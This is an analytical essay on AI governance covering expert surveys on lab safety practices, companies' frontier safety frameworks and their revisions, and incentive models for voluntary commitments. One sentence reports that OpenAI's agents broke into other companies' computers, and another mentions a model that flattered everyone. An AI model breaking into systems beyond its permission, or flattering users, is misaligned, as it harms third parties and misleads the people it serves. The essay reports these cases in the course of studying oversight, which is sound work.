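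A later survey gives the narrower version some support. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements about thresholds on the earlier survey's scale. One statement was that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold. Private-sector respondents averaged 0.50 and everyone else 1.33, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. With 98 statements, a few gaps like this would appear by chance, and the private sector includes many firms that don't develop frontier models. Still, the results of both surveys point in the same direction on much the same question.

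### The effect of abstract wording

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reports high agreement with abstractly worded statements. The researchers suspected that respondents would have agreed less if the statements had specified exactly how to carry out each practice. They called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others could then work out the details of the broadly supported practices.

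This is a reasonable way to draw up an agenda. The paper also offers its findings to regulators, for whom this approach works less well because a legal provision consists largely of the details that the statements left out.

The survey gives some evidence of how much details affect agreement, because a few statements are more specific versions of others. Of the respondents, 98 per cent agreed that labs should assess risks before deploying a model, and the average score was 1.90. When the statement was that labs should repeat the assessment for significant updates to a deployed model, 80 per cent agreed, 14 per cent disagreed and the average was 1.14. The statement that labs should do the same assessment before using a model internally averaged 0.97. These two statements only specify which models the nearly unanimous principle covers. The one about updates would have applied to the GPT-4o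 update of April 2025, if that update counted as significant.

Deployment shows a similar pattern. Respondents gave 1.80 to "appropriate safety restrictions" but 1.33 to releasing models in stages and 1.19 to releasing them only through an interface that the company controls. The word "appropriate" let each respondent imagine the restrictions they already favoured. The researchers instead thought the specific statements scored lower because they were still too general, since the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. Both explanations could be true, because a statement can name a method without saying when to use it.

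### Who answered, and who chose the statements

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, obtained two reviews of the paper. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both reviewers rated it highly. Their reservations concern how much the consensus reported in the paper proves.

*Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warns that safety-minded people may be over-represented among the survey's respondents, and that abstract agreement is a poor guide to what companies would do. The reviewer asked whether respondents would still support outside audits if these significantly delayed product releases, which can't be determined from the survey.

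The worry about sampling is fair. The researchers chose the 92 experts themselves, looking for people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they admit they were probably biased towards people they knew. Of the 51 who replied, 25 worked at AI companies. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 listed Google DeepMind as their employer.

Most of those invited would support the emergency plan even if all 41 people who didn't reply had disagreed with it. In that case, 49 of the 92, or 53 per cent, would still have been in favour. The choice of whom to invite matters more. Specialists in AI safety are well informed about whether companies should prepare for emergencies, but they are probably also more inclined to say yes, so their answers don't show what product managers think.

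The second reviewer objected to the choice of statements. The researchers took some of them from what the labs were already doing or planning, so company staff may have been endorsing their employers' policies. The paper's three examples of such statements, on risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party model audits, ranked first, second and joint third for agreement. This doesn't prove that the reasoning is circular, because a good practice would attract both companies and experts, but it means that the highest levels of agreement in the survey are the least independent of company policy. The objection applies less to the emergency plan, since no lab was publicly known to have one.

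### The same plan with a deadline, a tester and a penalty

Suppose the statement about emergency plans had read as follows:

> By 1 July 2027, every AGI lab must carry out its emergency response plan in front of an accredited outside tester. A lab that fails may not deploy a new model until it passes.

Nobody has asked a panel of experts about this version. But later surveys asked about similar elements, mostly in connection with thresholds, and their results suggest where the 96 per cent would start to disagree.

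The deadline divides people who had seemed to agree, even though it looks like the mildest addition. The original gave no date, so some of them will find 2027 too late and others too early. A single date also leaves open how often to repeat the test. In the thresholds survey, Schuett and colleagues found strong support for checking models before deployment (1.46) and at regular intervals (1.41), and slightly less for checking every new version (1.30). For a company that updates its models every few weeks, checking every version would be far more demanding than an annual drill. Legislators have to choose a date anyway. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028, almost 18 months later, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

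People disagree more about who should do the testing. Respondents to the thresholds survey gave a score of 1.28 to having accredited third parties check whether a model exceeds a threshold, 0.89 to having state bodies do it, and 0.79 to having the companies do it themselves. When the statement allowed "unaccredited or accredited" auditors, support fell by about 0.8 points to 0.46, and this was among the five statements on which opinion varied most. Someone would still have to decide who grants accreditation and how much of a company's live systems a tester may see. Experts at a workshop that accompanied the 2023 survey listed how to allow outside scrutiny without exposing sensitive information as an unsolved problem.

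Agreement looks weakest on penalties. Enforcement in general is popular. Workshop participants made it a central theme, and a statement that governments should be able to enforce thresholds scored 1.46 in the later survey, although Schuett and colleagues concede that some respondents may have misread it. But respondents gave an average rating of 0.00 to a statement that current risk estimates are too unreliable to justify strict rules, such as a ban on deploying any model that exceeds a risk threshold.

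That result may overstate the resistance to a penalty for failing a drill. Some people who distrust strict rules about risk estimates might accept one about drills, because a tester can watch staff withdraw a model but cannot observe a probability of catastrophe. They would still have to agree on what triggers a withdrawal in a real emergency, and using capability thresholds to decide when to roll back or shut down a deployed system scored only 0.71.

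Making a measure compulsory doesn't eliminate support for it. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to assume that the law required each of 27 measures and that companies carried them out well. Depending on the kind of risk, 62 to 87 per cent agreed that third-party audits would reduce it. For a harsher measure, limits set by third parties that would trigger a halt, the range was lower but still a majority, at 51 to 78 per cent. However, the experts were judging whether these measures would work, not whether they wanted them, and the assumption of good execution removes the main uncertainty about an emergency plan.

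A penalty could also change the plan. A lab that stands to lose a product launch has a strong incentive to write a plan that is easy to carry out and to propose an undemanding test scenario. Respondents to the thresholds survey recognised the same danger with thresholds, giving 1.20 to the statement that a measure can stop being good once it becomes a target. To prevent this, the tester would have to choose the scenario and judge the quality of the plan, but the 2023 statement leaves both decisions to the lab.

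## How commitments are worded and revised

The experts in the 2023 survey left the details of an emergency plan to the companies, and a year later the Seoul commitments largely did the same for severe risks in general. By METR's count, four more companies had joined the original sixteen by December 2025. Each company promises to assess its models' risks, set thresholds, say what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below the thresholds.

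This rule is strict on paper, but how much it binds a company depends on the wording of the company's own framework. The text sets no common threshold, requires no particular method of assessment and includes no test of whether a safeguard is good enough.

### What five companies promise to stop

The table lists the promises of five leading developers. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are based on the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

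| Company | Document | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | To delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its rivals have strong safeguards and it does not |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Not to deploy a model of "High" capability before reducing its risks sufficiently, and to halt development at "Critical" capability until safeguards are adequate |
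| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, September 2025 | To deploy a model that reaches a critical capability level only after an internal body accepts the case that it is safe |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | To stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | None that is firm: it "may" temporarily shut a system down, a wording that its 2026 framework repeats |

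### Clauses that leave a company free

A single verb is often enough to weaken a promise. xAI writes that it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures. Google DeepMind writes that its safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough, "may be updated if deemed necessary".

Other clauses sound firm but let the company judge whether it has met the condition. OpenAI won't deploy a model of High capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Even a numerical threshold can leave much to judgement. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if it observes or expects two years' normal progress in one, and if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and likely to bring further acceleration. If developers normally get 3 times the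 computing power and 3 times the efficiency each year, they advance by a factor of 9, so two years' progress in one means a factor of about 81.

The multiplication is easy, but nobody can directly observe how fast the field would have moved without AI's help. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers, who had access to a private version of the report, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for its share offering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had decided "based on what we expect from future models", not on current ones. In an assessment dated the day before the filing, the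 company had concluded that its newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but they show how hard it would be for an outsider to prove that a company had declared a threshold met too late.

Safety staff may also reach a clear conclusion and be overruled. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks." Leadership can also decide without consulting the group, although the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision together. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument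 that rivals' models are already dangerous.

That argument appears in several frameworks. Meta's critical threshold applies only to a model that "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model no longer meets it once a rival's model can do the same. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk its model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released.

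OpenAI's clause on rivals, adopted in April 2025, allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It must first confirm that such a release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. To avoid a race to the bottom, it must also remain more protective than the rival and share information that supports this claim.

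These conditions make OpenAI's clause narrower than Meta's, and outsiders could see when the company used it. But the least careful developer would still set the baseline for everyone else. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the risk-management organisation SaferAI, points out that when one company lowers its standards, the baseline falls for every company that measures itself against it. It also cites the industry's reply, from the Frontier Model Forum, that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

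Finally, a company can change the document. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect. It could therefore replace a rule on the day the rule would have applied, and outsiders would learn of the change with no time to object.

### How the frameworks compare

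METR looked for nine elements in the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve included a way of updating the policy, but only nine included conditions for halting deployment and only eight for halting development. All twelve also included some safeguards on deployed models and some form of accountability. Only seven committed to testing methods meant to draw out a model's full abilities.

METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strong it was. For instance, it counts both xAI and Anthropic as having conditions for halting deployment.

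SaferAI measured the strength of the commitments by scoring the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave "we may consider" fewer points than "we will". The total score gave equal weight to four areas: finding risks, analysing them against thresholds, treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

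| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Finding risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
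| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The best company scored 34 per cent against a deliberately demanding benchmark, which the researchers borrowed from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. A fairer comparison is with what the twelve companies have already agreed to between them. A developer that adopted the best provision from any of them on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18. The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions add up to 75 per cent and the median is 20. It's hard to blame that gap on the novelty of AI, because appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no scientific breakthrough.

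The scores measure documents, so a company that publishes little will score badly even if it is careful, and a careless one that writes well will score better than it deserves. This probably explains why Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind, even though another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent for their safety work more broadly. SaferAI discloses that it has a conflict of interest, because it helped to write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that finished third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

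### Stopping a model and withdrawing one

A promise to halt mostly concerns models that a company has yet to finish or release, while a contingency plan mostly concerns models that people are already using. SaferAI found, for example, that OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" does not address withdrawing a model from use.

Companies that score well for their policy on halting often score badly for escalation procedures, which include incident response. Meta shared the top score for halting, 50 per cent, with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but scored 10 per cent or less for escalation, as did Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere. NVIDIA had the best score for escalation, 75 per cent, but no more than 25 per cent for halting. It had promised "regular safety drills" to stress-test its emergency response plans, a practice that the experts endorsed in 2023 and most later texts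 left out.

METR's nine common elements do not include incident response. This may be because the frameworks developed around dangerous capabilities, and the central question was whether to build or release the next model. Yet a promise about incidents is much easier to check than a promise to halt. An outsider can ask for the record of a drill every year, but can test a promise to halt only when a model reaches the threshold, and by then the company may have rewritten the promise.

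Anthropic's policy no longer includes its commitment to hold exercises. Version 3.4 lists eight governance measures, none of which is an exercise or an incident procedure. The company's changelog doesn't mention the removal, because its entry for version 3.0 contains only "a comprehensive rewrite" and a link to a summary. The exercises may well continue. Anthropic covers its legal obligations in separate documents, and California requires it to describe how it responds to critical incidents. But readers can no longer use the policy to hold the company to running exercises.

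### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and its central commitment was a pledge to pause. As GovAI describes it, the company defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. If it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

In Version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic kept the pledge but relaxed the testing rules that supported it. The original had required new tests every three months and a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in effective computing power. Anthropic replaced the margin with informal estimates and extended the interval to six months. In its notes on each revision, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the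 sixfold margin. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track whether it followed them.

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, but its old policy required it to reduce its own risks to an acceptable level regardless of what the others did. If it paused while they continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and promote the public benefit, and the world could end up less safe. The company acknowledges that this situation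 "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also says that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough, and that it found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. It now asks developers for a strong argument that a model is safe, but leaves open how they make it. The company admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, probably under national regulation.

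The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Instead, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks, with outside review in some circumstances.

Some duty to delay survives, in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

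- Anthropic has such a model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions match theirs.

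In the intermediate case, several companies are nearly level with one another and at least one has poor safeguards. The policy requires no delay here, although this case may be both the most likely and the most dangerous. Anthropic adds that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The collective action argument is serious, but it doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic needed to drop the whole pledge. Version 2.2 already had an exception for reckless rivals, under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections. The old text required the company to pause unless its rivals' conduct excused it, while the new text requires a pause only if their conduct makes pausing safe. When the facts about rivals are unclear, as Anthropic expects them to be, the old text would therefore require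 a pause and the new text would not.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, defends the change by saying that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself irrevocably. This defense is a good answer to the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means that the original promise was weaker than many readers believed. GovAI sees value in a company being honest about its constraints, but worries that others will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

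Anthropic then made four smaller revisions by July 2026. In April, version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and later that month version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 narrowed the research threshold so that a steady rate of progress would not meet it, even if the rate would have been far slower without AI. It also guaranteed access to the completely unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, and required the company to disclose each redaction in the public version. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

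By then the company had used its freedom to pause. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, put the delay at six weeks and quoted Amodei as saying it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

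The delay is evidence that a company can stop without a rule forcing it to. In the essay that announced it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable but argues for slowing down, and he describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary and unilateral. However, the same people who chose to pause will decide when their progress is satisfactory. The old pledge, despite its exceptions, tied the end of a pause to protections the company had described beforehand.

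### Telling an improvement from a retreat

Some of the early rules were worth dropping. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its staff to test often rather than thoroughly, and that nobody could calculate the sixfold safety margin confidently. Keeping such rules for consistency would have wasted effort and produced falsely precise figures. Any framework written in 2023 was bound to contain mistakes like these, and a company that could never correct them would have good reason to promise as little as possible.

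But this argument supports changing how a company measures danger much more than it supports changing what the company must do once it finds the danger. Better knowledge of testing methods is no reason to replace "will" with "may" in a commitment.

xAI made that replacement in 2025. Its draft of February used "would" for many commitments, and the version of August used "may" throughout. A commitment to notify law enforcement immediately became "we may notify", and a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards disappeared. Google DeepMind's move from version 2.0 to 3.0 of its framework was more mixed. The new version covers a wider range of risks than any other framework in SaferAI's study. However, the company replaced a threshold of roughly twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the names of three internal councils with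 "appropriate governance function". SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes at either company, and contrasts them with the long public explanation that accompanied Anthropic's version 3.

Explaining a change lets outsiders judge it but doesn't make it an improvement. A more useful test is whether an outsider could catch a breach more easily under the new wording. Openly lowering a requirement can be an honest correction that people can debate, but making it vague prevents that debate because nobody can show that the company has fallen short.

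The timing of a revision can also make it less convincing. xAI's February draft included thresholds for hacking abilities. Grok 4 exceeded them, and the August version, published shortly after the model's release, left them out. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered some kinds of insider, eight days before releasing the first model it applied the standard to. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that few employees could steal a model and that the larger danger was outsiders getting around the safeguards. That argument would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the company had less to gain from it.

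The table applies these tests to six revisions. The verdicts are matters of judgement and cover only the texts, because a company can make its practice stricter while weakening its written commitments.

| Revision | Stated reason | Is a breach easier to catch? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: tests every six months instead of three | More thorough tests | No change, as the interval is still a number | Probably an improvement, despite the missed deadline |
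| Anthropic, May 2025: some insiders left out of a security standard | Theft by staff is a minor route to harm | No change, but the standard is lower | A small retreat with a fair reason and bad timing |
| xAI, August 2025: "may" for "would" | None found | Much harder | Retreat |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: "historical rates" for a factor of two | None found | Harder | Retreat |
| Anthropic, February 2026: unconditional pause pledge dropped, risk reports added | Collective action problem | Harder for the pause, easier for the company's reasoning | Retreat on action, improvement in disclosure |
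| Anthropic, April 2026: the Trust may request outside review | Not given in the changelog | Easier | Improvement |

A good record of changes makes such judgements possible. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists each former goal's original wording, deadline and outcome. In February 2026, for example, the company set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined, with a deadline of January 2027. It reported success in October 2026 and explained how it had made the comparison. Anthropic explicitly calls the roadmap's goals "not hard commitments", yet it keeps more detailed records of them than of its firmer commitments.

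Companies could also keep the power to amend their commitments but limit it. They could announce a weaker rule some months before it takes effect, or apply it only to models they have not yet begun to train. Either limit would let them correct a bad rule but make it difficult to drop a good one just as it was about to constrain them.

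## Why endorsing costs little and carrying out costs more

A company that publishes a safety promise gets most of the benefit immediately but takes on most of the burden later, if at all. This helps explain why safety frameworks contain vague verbs and conveniently timed revisions. It can happen without dishonesty, because people who sincerely believe in a practice can still keep putting it off.

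### What a company gains and what it pays

A company that endorses a practice reassures its customers and appeals to AI researchers who worry about safety and can choose their employer. It also gives lawmakers a reason to wait. When the heads of the biggest AI developers endorsed slower development in September 2026, Berkowitz (2026) suggested in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Such a statement takes little more than the staff time needed to word it.

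Carrying out an emergency plan takes engineers away from building products, because they have to keep an old version of the model working, practise switching to it and be on call at night. Safety work can also delay a release. A shutdown loses sales while it lasts, and the lost revenue can far exceed the legal penalty for doing nothing. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher contrasts the maximum fine of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53 with Anthropic's revenue, which was then approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, a full shutdown would cost the company about $55 million a day, or the amount of the maximum fine every 26 minutes.

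Written records add a legal risk. If a drill shows that the rollback fails, the report could help a prosecutor or an injured customer prove that the company knew about the problem. A company that never held the drill has no such report. Legal risk may also make companies promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with the law instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher, whose watchdog group tracks changes to such policies, calls the new document significantly thinner, with no binding safeguards attached to its tiers of risk.

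The burden of carrying out a plan can even affect whether staff recognise a danger. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its pledge to pause had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think the company had actually made unreasonable calls, but a rule that relies on a company's own assessment is weakest when finding a danger would oblige the company to make a large sacrifice.

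### Why preparation earns little credit

Suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance each year of a failure serious enough to need its emergency plan. It has about a 73 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of getting through three years without such a failure. During those years, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has a well-rehearsed plan or an empty document. If a failure does happen and the plan works, the incident stays small, and people may reasonably assume that it was always going to be small.

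In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found a similar problem in American elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. An AI company's customers and investors probably know even less about its duty roster than voters know about their local flood defences.

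### A model of signing without acting

A simple model shows how these incentives combine. A company carries out a practice if

chance of exposure × loss if exposed > cost of carrying it out

Exposure means that outsiders find out the company has not done what it promised. The resulting loss includes departing customers and staff as well as any fine. If that loss is 10 units, the chance of exposure is 20 per cent and keeping the promise costs 3 units, the expected loss is only 2 units. The company therefore signs the pledge but does not act on it.

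Part of that cost comes from competition, since a delay hurts a company more when its rivals keep releasing products. If the rivals also carried out the practice, the cost might fall to 1. The expected loss would still be 2, which is more than the cost, so the company would carry out the practice too.

Both outcomes are stable. When nobody acts, a company that acted alone would pay 3 to avoid an expected loss of 2. When everybody acts, a company that stopped would save 1 but take on an expected loss of 2. The same companies, with the same values, could therefore settle into either pattern. Economists call this an assurance game, because each player would do its part if assured that the others would do theirs.

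Outside checking raises the chance of exposure. With these numbers there are two turning points, at 10 and 30 per cent:

| Chance of exposure | Expected loss | If rivals don't act (cost 3) | If rivals act (cost 1) | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | Doesn't act | Doesn't act | Nobody acts |
| 20% | 2 | Doesn't act | Acts | Either |
| 40% | 4 | Acts | Acts | Everybody acts |

A larger penalty could have the same effect, but with a 20 per cent chance of exposure, the loss would have to rise from 10 to more than 15 before a company would act alone.

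Weaker checks can still help. Suppose the cost of complying falls steadily from 3 to 1 as more rivals comply. At a 20 per cent chance of exposure, a company complies once more than half of its rivals have. At 25 per cent, it complies once more than a quarter have.

The numbers are invented, but they help separate two problems that people often confuse. Slowing development is expensive mainly because rivals might not slow down too, whereas an emergency drill occupies some engineers for a few days and gives no competitor a lead. If the drill costs 1 whatever rivals do, a company will skip it only when the chance of being found out is below 10 per cent. The chance could plausibly be that low while outsiders see neither the plan nor the record of the drill. Competition therefore can't be a company's main excuse for neglecting contingency planning, and an inspector would probably achieve more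 than an agreement between companies.

### Cheap talk, ceremony and forestalling the law

Voluntary commitments deserve this scrutiny because, as Rost points out, they are what governs the most capable AI systems. Older scholarship gives several reasons why they might change little.

In economics, cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker nothing and does not bind it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still be informative, but less so as the interests of speaker and listener diverge. A careless developer benefits from promising regular drills as much as a careful one does, so the promise doesn't help an outsider tell them apart. A costly signal can help because, as *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explained, a signal is informative when it is easier to send for those who have the quality in question. Letting an outsider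 choose the date of a live rollback test would be such a signal, because the test would be easy for a company whose rollback works and embarrassing for one whose rollback doesn't.

Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained empty procedures without assuming any wish to mislead. *Institutionalized Organizations* argues that organisations adopt departments, plans and procedures partly because society regards them as proper, and gain legitimacy and resources by having them. When the procedures get in the way of the work, organisations keep them on paper but do the daily work differently, which is known as decoupling. It lasts because managers avoid close inspection and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. A developer could have a sincere safety team, a detailed emergency plan and a night-shift engineer who has never read it. Checking that the plan exists would not reveal this problem,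 but an unannounced call to the engineer during a night shift might.

Companies may also do real work to prevent regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this in stages. Firms choose how much to clean up voluntarily, citizens then decide whether demanding a law is worth the expense of organising, and only then might the government act. Firms clean up just enough to make organising not worthwhile. In American data, releases of toxic chemicals fell more where the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater. This account is more favourable to companies than the other two, and the paper describes conditions in which everybody gains by avoiding the expense of a political fight. But if public pressure fades, firms have less reason to continue.

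The September 2026 statements partly fit this account. They came 51 days before the midterm elections, while legislators were pressing to stay in session to deal with AI and Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to make the most advanced systems illegal. But they also came less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' computers, so we can't tell from the timing whether the executives were more afraid of the law or of the technology.

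### What happened in the chemical industry

The best-studied test of a promise without penalties is Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, adopted in 1988. Four years earlier, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and ruined the industry's reputation. Members of the association had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and emergency response. In its early years the programme required no outside audit and had no explicit penalties.

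In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared the programme's members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file by law. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared factories with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Since emissions were falling across the industry, a member could truthfully advertise its progress even if the programme had contributed nothing.

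Because companies chose whether to join, members may have differed from non-members in ways that King and Lenox could not measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on more than 3,000 plants up to 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme, a worse result than King and Lenox had found.

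The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimates that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69 per cent, or about three accidents a year for every hundred plants. The estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution made companies more likely to join but did not affect accidents in any other way, which is open to doubt. If the estimate is even roughly right, though, it isn't fair to cite Responsible Care as proof that voluntary programmes achieve nothing.

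Under the model, a possible reason for the difference is that an explosion is hard to hide and destroys the company's own plant, so both the chance of exposure and the loss are high. Pollution spreads its harm among other people, few of whom could trace it to one factory. By analogy, AI companies can be expected to prepare better for failures that their customers would notice within hours, such as an AI model that flatters everyone, than for internal failures that outsiders might never hear about.

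*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) gives more direct evidence on checking. It studied American facilities that had promised the environmental regulator that they would police themselves. The facilities were more likely to follow through if they were under heavy surveillance, as the model predicts. But they were less likely to follow through if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions, which the model does not predict. Perhaps a company that promises under threat only wants the threat to go away.

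### Slowing down if the others do

During 2026 the heads of three leading developers backed a slowdown that depended, to different degrees, on other companies. At Davos in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He answered, "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). In July, according to Semafor, he proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. Under his proposal, the developers would coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks.

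Anthropic's condition was more specific. In June, its *When AI builds itself* stated that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and could prove it. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they didn't ask any company to slow down at that point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

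The most detailed plan came from Anthropic's chief executive in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to accepting the evaluators, regardless of what its rivals did. In the model's terms, evaluators raise the chance of exposure and agreements lower the cost of acting, so the plan uses both available methods. Altman and Hassabis endorsed the plan's direction within hours.

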